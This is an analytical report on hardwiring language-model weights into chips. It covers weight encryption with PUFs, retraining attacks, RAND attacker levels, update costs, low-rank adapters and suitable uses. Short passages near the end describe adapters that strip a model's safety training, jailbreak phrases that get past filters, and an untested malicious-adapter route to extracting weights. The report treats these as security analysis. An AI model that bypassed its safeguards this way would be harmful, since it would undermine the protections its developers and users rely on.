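Here ε is a small fixed amount, so the altered weights do not stand out. Changing about 20 weights per layer was enough to disable ResNet-101, another image classifier. In a hardwired version, the factory would build the altered weights into the chip, and a small erasable memory would hold the corrections. Llama 3.1 8B has 224 large weight matrices. If 20 changes per matrix were enough to disable it, the chip would need 4,480 corrections, or about 18 kilobytes at 4 bytes each.

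### Tying the weights to one device

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on tiny, random manufacturing differences. Given the same input (a challenge), two chips with identical designs produce different outputs (responses). A chip can use its response as a key without storing the key permanently.

*A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property in Neural Network Models* (Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2026) describes encrypting selected weights by combining them with PUF responses using XOR, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. If a weight is 0110 and the response is 1011, the device stores 1101. Applying the same response to 1101 recovers 0110. A copied machine whose response is 0001 gets 1100, which is the wrong weight.

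The tests used four small networks, each with part of one layer encrypted. Accuracy dropped significantly when only 5% of that layer's weights were encrypted. A network that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative did no better than random guessing when 10–20% were encrypted. The largest layer had about 100,000 weights, and the PUF was simulated in software.

The scheme protects only against a thief who copies the stored file. The device decrypts the weights when it loads the model and leaves them in main memory, so someone who can read that memory gets the original model. The scheme would also need a lot of storage for large models, because the device stores 12 bytes for each encrypted weight, including the weight's position and its challenge. Encrypting 20% of a model with 8 billion weights would add about 19 gigabytes, almost five times the size of the model itself at 4 bits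 per weight.

A more basic problem with PUFs is that their responses differ from chip to chip, while every copy of a hardwired chip has the same ROM, so the ROM cannot contain weights encrypted for one particular chip. Each chip could instead use its PUF to protect a stored copy of a shared key. This would make the key harder to read under a microscope, but a thief who extracted it from one chip could use it to decrypt the ROM of any other chip.

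Analog arrays suit this approach better because the owner writes each one separately. In Rahman and Burleson's design, for example, each chip could use its own PUF to derive the key that rearranges its connections.

Tobar, Nassar and Henkel propose a related scheme for memory cells that store several bits each in *Cross-Layer Security Through Multi-Level Cell Memories* (2026). Their method disguises the weights, and circuits on the processor restore them. They say the method adds negligible delay. It is meant for weights in a separate memory chip, where it would stop someone who could read only that chip. If all the processors used the same conversion, a thief who worked out the circuits on one could decode the weights from any device.

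### Retraining around the missing part

Accuracy without the key is a poor measure of these partial locks, because a thief would try to repair the damaged model before using it. In the scheme by Dorfmeister and colleagues, the stored file lists which weights are encrypted, so a thief could set those weights to zero and train only them. For the digit-recognition network with 20% of the layer encrypted, the thief would have to train about 20,000 weights.

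Dorfmeister and colleagues acknowledge this type of attack. They suggest that a lock that reduces accuracy by only a few percentage points might be harder to notice and so harder to remove, but they have not tested this. Goldstein and colleagues report that their swaps withstood attempts to guess the key, both by trying random keys and by repeatedly modifying the most promising ones, but a thief who retrains the model does not need the key.

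Other research suggests that repairs would often work. In the simulations of analog chips, training a small adapter greatly improved a badly damaged Llama 3.1 8B. That damage affected weights throughout the model, whereas the scheme by Cai and colleagues changes only a few. A thief could also reverse their calculation to find the weights whose adjustment would reduce the model's error fastest. The computing for a repair would cost a few thousand dollars for a model the size of Phi-3-mini, which is unlikely to stop anyone who could afford to photograph the chip.

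The owner could hide more of the model, such as OLMoE's attention layers, which contain about 270 million weights. At 4 bits each, they would fit in about 140 megabytes of erasable memory. A thief who photographed the rest of the chip would have to train new attention layers from scratch. This would take more work than repairing scattered errors, but probably much less than training the whole model, because the thief would already have the other 96% of the weights. Nobody seems to have measured how much training this would take.

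Hiding more of the weights makes retraining harder for a thief, but it also requires more rewritable memory and more circuits to protect it. If enough of the weights are hidden, the chip becomes an ordinary accelerator that loads encrypted weights. Encrypting the whole ROM avoids this trade-off because the thief would have no usable weights to start from.

### RAND's attacker levels

RAND sorts attackers into five categories by their resources. OC1, the lowest, covers amateurs. OC2 covers professionals who make opportunistic attempts, and OC3 covers criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, and OC5 covers the highest-priority operations of the most capable ones. RAND describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each intended to stop the matching category. It recommends confidential computing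 for SL4 and SL5.

No single device is enough to meet any of these levels, because they also cover staff, buildings and suppliers. But the costs of the attacks give a rough idea of where hardwiring would help.

OC1 and OC2 attackers mostly work remotely. If the owner also guards the checkpoint, either design should prevent them from getting the weights from the production servers.

Hardwiring adds the most protection against OC3. A dishonest cloud administrator could afford the equipment for TEE.fail and would already have access to the servers. Photographing a chip like HC1 would be much harder for the same person, because it would require rare skills and cost at least $45,000 in machine time for one layer. But OC3 also includes insiders at the chip's designer or factory, and hardwiring makes theft easier for them unless the ROM is encrypted.

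An OC4 attacker may already own suitable microscopes and employ people who know how to use them. An OC5 operation's budget can reach $1 billion. Photographing one layer of each chip in a 50-chip model would cost at most about $305 million at the slowest rate considered earlier, so the operation could afford to read even two layers. At these levels, the owner has to keep the attacker from getting a chip at all.

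RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes data centers designed to protect model weights from theft. They would use purpose-built hardware with as few features as possible, fixed software, limited network connections and strict entry controls. RAND recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response, and says that companies could build them with existing technology. Hardwired chips would suit such a data center well, because they need very little software and physical security would keep attackers from examining them under a microscope. The owner would still have to protect the weights while the chips were being designed and manufactured elsewhere.

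## Which models can live with frozen weights

Fixed weights would cause little trouble for an owner whose model rarely changes, but an owner who replaces the weights every few months would soon have a large stock of obsolete chips. How much this matters depends on how quickly a factory can deliver new chips and how much the owner can correct in the model without them.

### Why hardwired chips cannot train a model

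During training, a computer runs the model on some text, measures the error, and calculates how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger. This slope is called the gradient. The computer then moves every weight a short distance in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

A training step with a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of 0.5 changes a weight from 0.200 to 0.195. Training a small model like Phi-3-mini on 3.3 trillion tokens took about 825,000 steps, if each step used 4 million tokens. A hardwired chip would need new photomasks for every step, which would take 137,500 years at two months per step.

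Analog arrays can change their weights, but not this often. If setting a cell accurately took ten pulses per step, 825,000 steps would take over 8 million pulses. Cells that survive only a million writes would wear out long before training finished.

The changes are also too small for the cells to store. Suppose a typical weight in a layer is 0.0200 and a training step should raise it to 0.0201. With the programming noise that IBM measured, the writing error would be roughly 0.0020 to 0.0036, or 20 to 36 times as large as the intended change. Designers can add up the small changes in digital memory and rewrite a cell only when the total is large enough. This also reduces the number of writes, but an intruder who recorded the starting weights and all the changes could reconstruct the model.

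Occasional updates are much easier. An owner who rewrote an analog array every month for ten years would write each weight only 120 times.

### Two months from weights to chips

Bajic says Taalas can turn a model it has never seen before into hardware in two months. Taalas reuses nearly all of an existing chip design and changes two metal layers, whereas OpenAI needed a whole new design for its first chip. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, describes that chip's nine-month development cycle as ultra-fast.

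Two months would be too short to make a modern chip from bare silicon. As a rule of thumb, a factory needs 1 to 1.5 days per mask, so a chip with 70 masks takes 70 to 105 days. The factory can save most of this time by storing partly finished wafers until the weights arrive, as Liu and colleagues propose for HNLPU. Two months would then need to cover only making the new masks, adding the remaining layers, packaging and testing, which is plausible for a single chip.

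Taalas does not appear to have published dates that would let outsiders check the claim. Willison (2026) noted in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that the chip announced in February 2026 carried a model from July 2024, and guessed that the lead time was long. That gap includes the time spent developing the chip itself, so a second model would be a better test. Bajic expected one in the company's laboratory by spring 2026, but ServeTheHome's August article on the AMD deal mentions only the Llama chip.

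Even if the claim is true, two months is a long time for a leading model, because AI companies released new versions of their main models every few months in 2026. If a developer released a new version every three months and sent the weights to the factory on release day, its chips would hold the newest version for only one month in three. If it released one every month, its chips would never hold the newest version.

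The developer could delay each release until the chips were ready, but a competitor might release a better model in the meantime. It could also order the chips before it finished testing the model. If the tests then found a serious problem, the developer would have to scrap the chips or use them anyway.

Some customers would accept an older model if it were much faster. Anthropic sold a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that originally delivered over 100 tokens a second, compared with about 40 in the standard mode, according to SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras faster tokens please*. The investment firm Activant Capital reports that SemiAnalysis spent 80% of its Claude Code budget on fast mode, at six times the standard price, and that its developers did not want to move to the better Opus 4.7 because it had no fast mode. This is one company's experience, and its developers were only one version behind,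 but it suggests that a hardwired model could keep some customers for a while after a better one appeared.

### What each new version costs

Liu and colleagues originally estimated that a first version of HNLPU would cost $184 million, including $64.6 million for photomasks. Putting new weights on it would cost $44.3 million, including $36.9 million for masks. Over three years, an owner would pay:

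| New weights | Updates after the first version | Total development cost | Time the chips hold the newest weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 2 | $273 million | 10 months in 12 |
| Every quarter | 11 | $671 million | 1 month in 3 |
| Every month | 35 | $1.73 billion | Never |

The last column assumes that HNLPU could match Taalas's two months. The costs are for new weights only. Liu and colleagues list changes to the model's dimensions as future work, so an owner who wanted a larger model or a different arrangement of layers might have to pay for another first version.

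Whether these sums are affordable depends on the cost of the alternative. Liu and colleagues compare eight HNLPU systems with 10,000 H100 graphics processors, which would cost $530 million over three years, including electricity. On those figures, the owner could update the weights seven times, or about every four and a half months, before hardwiring became more expensive. The eight systems would also produce 4.4 times as much text as the graphics processors.

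But the comparison assumes that an H100 produces only 45 tokens a second. GPT-oss uses about 5 billion of its weights for each token, or 2.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second, so it could in theory generate about 1,300 tokens a second for one user, and more in total by serving many users at once. If each H100 produced 1,000 tokens a second, 2,000 of them would match the eight HNLPU systems and cost about $106 million over three years at the paper's prices. Hardwiring would then be more expensive even if the weights never changed.

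In a January 2026 revision, Liu and colleagues cut their estimate for the first version to between $59.46 million and $123.5 million. The two options would then cost about the same, provided the owner seldom changed the weights.

Taalas should have lower mask costs because it changes fewer layers. One of its executives, Paresh Kharya, told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as ordering customised chips for it in reasonable volumes. By that ratio, a model that cost $1 billion to train would need $10 million worth of chips. The ratio is less favourable for small revisions, because $1 million of further training can change every weight in the model, and the owner would then need as many new chips as for a completely new one.

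For a large fleet, the chips could cost more than the masks. At the defect rate assumed earlier, a wafer yields about 28 flawless HC1 chips. If a wafer costs $10,000, each chip costs about $360, so replacing 100,000 of them costs about $36 million before packaging, circuit boards and labour. An owner of graphics processors can send new weights to the whole fleet over a network for almost nothing.

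### Changing a fixed model with an adapter

An adapter lets the owner change a hardwired model's behaviour without making new chips. HC1 supports a common kind called a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. For each fixed grid of weights W, the chip keeps two much thinner grids, A and B, in rewritable memory. Together they have the same effect as changing W to:

W + BA

The chip leaves W unchanged. It calculates Wx in the fixed circuits and B(Ax) in ordinary ones, then adds the results. The small grid in the earlier analog example turned inputs of 3 and 2 into outputs of 4 and −1. Suppose A is the row (0.5, 0) and B is a column containing 1 and 2. Then Ax is 0.5 × 3 + 0 × 2 = 1.5, and multiplying B by this gives 1.5 and 3. Adding these to the original outputs gives 5.5 and 2, the same result as changing the two weights for the first input from 2 and −3 to 2.5 and −2.

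The saving appears in larger grids, such as a 4,096 × 4,096 grid, which has about 16.8 million weights. If A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns (a rank of 16), together they contain 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Adapters of this rank for all 224 large grids in Llama 3.1 8B would contain about 42 million numbers. At 16 bits each, they would fill 84 megabytes of SRAM, which takes about 4 billion transistors, compared with the 53 billion in HC1.

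kaitchup, in *Taalas HC1*, suggests that large adapters offer "endless possibilities" even on an old model. The chip's memory sets a limit, however. Adapters with a rank of 256 would need 64 billion transistors, more than the whole chip has.

A rank of 16 also means the adapter can respond to only 16 combinations of a grid's 4,096 inputs. Such an adapter can often change a model's tone, teach it a document format or specialise it for one task. In the analog simulations, it repaired much of the damage from noise. It is unlikely to teach a model a large new field or make a small model as capable as a much larger one.

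Owners can also supply new information in the prompt. *Why we need continual learning*, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z, points out that the right text can greatly change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. A hardwired model could answer questions about this morning's news if the prompt included the article. But a longer prompt needs a larger KV cache, which for Llama 3.1 8B takes 131 kilobytes per token at 16 bits per number. Even if HC1 used every transistor outside its ROM for this cache, it would have room for only about 7,000 of the 128,000 tokens the model can handle, or 14,000 at 8 bits per number.

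### Adapters create new openings

Training an adapter usually requires a readable copy of the fixed weights. To find the gradient, a computer works backwards through the layers, multiplying by each weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped. Circuits wired for the forward calculation generally cannot do this, so the owner would train adapters on ordinary processors, using the original checkpoint. An owner who released a new adapter every week could not keep that checkpoint offline for long.

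Someone who can load their own adapters can also undo the owner's safety training. An adapter can make a model refuse to help with a weapon, but the relevant knowledge stays in the fixed weights, and a different adapter may make the model share it again.

A malicious adapter might help a thief extract the weights. An adapter with very large numbers would far outweigh one layer's normal output, so the thief could choose the next layer's input. This would give the thief some of the control that makes ITA easy to copy, although a chip that returned only text would reveal far less per request. Nobody appears to have tested such an attack. The chip could prevent it by accepting only adapters with the owner's digital signature, but then customers could not train their own.

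### Large models need many different chips

The table shows how many different chips various models would need at 20 billion weights per chip, which Taalas expects from its next generation. It also gives Liu and colleagues' estimates for a first version of each model on HNLPU chips, which hold fewer weights.

| Model | Weights | Different Taalas chips | First version on HNLPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 1 | $38 million |
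| QwQ | 32 billion | 2 | $69 million |
| GPT-oss 120B | 120 billion | 6 | $184 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 34 | $353 million |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 50 | $462 million |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 140 | No estimate |

A model with two trillion weights would need 100 chips, more than the "few tens of chips" that Kharya told The Next Platform would be enough even for trillions of weights. That estimate is right for a model with one trillion. Models are also growing quickly. Tensordyne, a competing chip company, cites unconfirmed reports that Claude Mythos 5 has 10 trillion weights. A model that large would need 500 different chips.

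Each chip needs its own masks, so updates become more expensive as models grow. If mask costs rise in proportion to HNLPU's, new weights for a trillion-weight model would cost about $308 million in masks alone. Taalas would need at least 100 masks to change two layers on each of 50 chips. At HNLPU's average of about $230,000 per mask, that comes to $23 million per update, or $276 million a year for monthly updates. The true figure could be higher because a factory sometimes needs several masks to print one fine metal layer.

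A fault in one design can also hold up the rest. If each new design had a 99% chance of working the first time, there would be only about a 60% chance that all 50 would. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the designs differ only in their weights and engineers can test the shared parts in advance. Repairs would still be awkward, because the owner would have to keep spares of all 50 chips, whereas a data centre can replace a failed H100 with any spare H100.

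### Safety benefits and problems

Once a factory has made a hardwired chip, nobody can alter its base weights. An intruder who took over the server could not train the model's safeguards out of those weights or add a backdoor to them. The owner could not quietly replace the base model on these chips with a cheaper or less cautious version. A safety inspector could test one chip and know that others from the same masks held the same base model, as long as the factory had made them correctly.

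These guarantees do not cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. An intruder could still change the adapter, the hidden instructions that a company adds to each prompt, or the software that filters the answers. The inspector would have to check these separately and repeatedly, because they can change quickly.

The same permanence makes flaws hard to fix. If users discover a phrase that makes the model ignore its safety training, a company that uses graphics processors can retrain the model and load the new weights the day they are ready. A company with hardwired chips can block the phrase with a filter or try to correct the behaviour with an adapter, but users may find variations that get past both. New chips would take at least two months. In the meantime, the company would have to accept the risk, shut down the service or move it to spare graphics processors.

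The company can at least switch off the chips in its own data centre. It can't do this with chips it has sold, unless it designed them to stop working without its permission. For example, a chip could require a signed licence for a certain number of tokens. A licence for 44 billion tokens would last an HC1 running at full speed for about a month. If the company discovered a dangerous flaw, it would stop issuing licences.

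The chip would check each licence using the company's public key. This key isn't secret, so the chip could store it in mask ROM. The chip would also need a permanent counter to stop users from reusing a licence. A skilled attacker might still disturb the circuit that checks licences, much as attackers unlocked the PIC16C84 by raising its voltage. Remote shutdown is also risky because anyone who stole the company's signing key could issue licences for faulty chips, and a mistake by the company could disable every working chip.

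### Candidate uses, from best to worst

The models best suited to hardwired chips tend to be the least valuable to steal. A company's newest and most capable model is worth the most to a thief, but it is also the one the company revises most often. By the time the company is willing to freeze a model for years, competitors may have released better ones.

| Rank | Use | How often the weights need to change | Who holds the chips | Main difficulty |
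|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long-supported data-centre model | Every year or less | Owner | Predicting demand |
| 2 | Small model in a consumer device | Once per product generation | Public | Thieves can buy the chip |
| 3 | Driving model in a vehicle | Whenever a safety fault appears | Public | Repairs require a physical recall |
| 4 | Research model | Daily or weekly | Developer | Chips are out of date on arrival |

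The best candidate is a model that many customers have built their work around. Changing it can break their software, so they may prefer an older model that behaves predictably. ServeTheHome notes that people still use OpenAI's GPT-oss models even though newer open models of similar size are much better. A company could run such a model on hardwired chips in its own locked facilities and keep graphics processors for newer models and sudden changes in demand. Before ordering the chips, it would still have to guess which model customers would want in a year or two.

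AMD seems well placed to offer this combination. It finished buying Taalas on 17 November 2026 for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional, as 박 reports in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (2026). Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) argues that AMD was also buying the two-month design cycle, as AI tools make new chips much cheaper to design.

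Consumer devices come second because people replace many of them every few years, and a model that transcribes speech or translates short messages may not need to change in that time. In *AI baked into silicon*, falkai recommends hardwired chips for wearables because they use little power. HC1 itself would be unsuitable because its card uses about 200 watts, according to The Next Platform. A phone or wearable would need a much smaller and slower chip. At HC1's density, 100 square millimetres of silicon would hold about a billion weights.

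Once devices containing such chips are on sale, a thief could buy several and examine the chips at leisure. Photographing one layer of a 100-square-millimetre chip would cost about $5,500 to $750,000, based on the three faster microscope rates used for HC1. Hardwiring would therefore give little protection to a small model that cost millions to develop, though it might be enough for one that a competitor could replace with a free download.

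Vehicles are a worse choice, even though hardwired chips could respond quickly without an internet connection. Cars often stay on the road for 15 years, and a model that misjudges an unusual road sign could kill someone. If replacing a chip cost $500 per car, correcting a fault in a million cars would cost $500 million, whereas a manufacturer could update rewritable memory by radio. It would be safer to hardwire only the parts of a model that rarely change, such as the early layers that detect edges and shapes, and keep the rest rewritable. But the most specialised weights would then be in ordinary memory, where a thief could look for them.

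Research models are the least suited to frozen weights. Researchers may produce several versions in a week, discard most of them and compare the internal results of the rest. A sealed chip is designed to hide those results. These unreleased versions often contain a company's most valuable secrets, and the company has to protect them on the general-purpose processors it uses for training.
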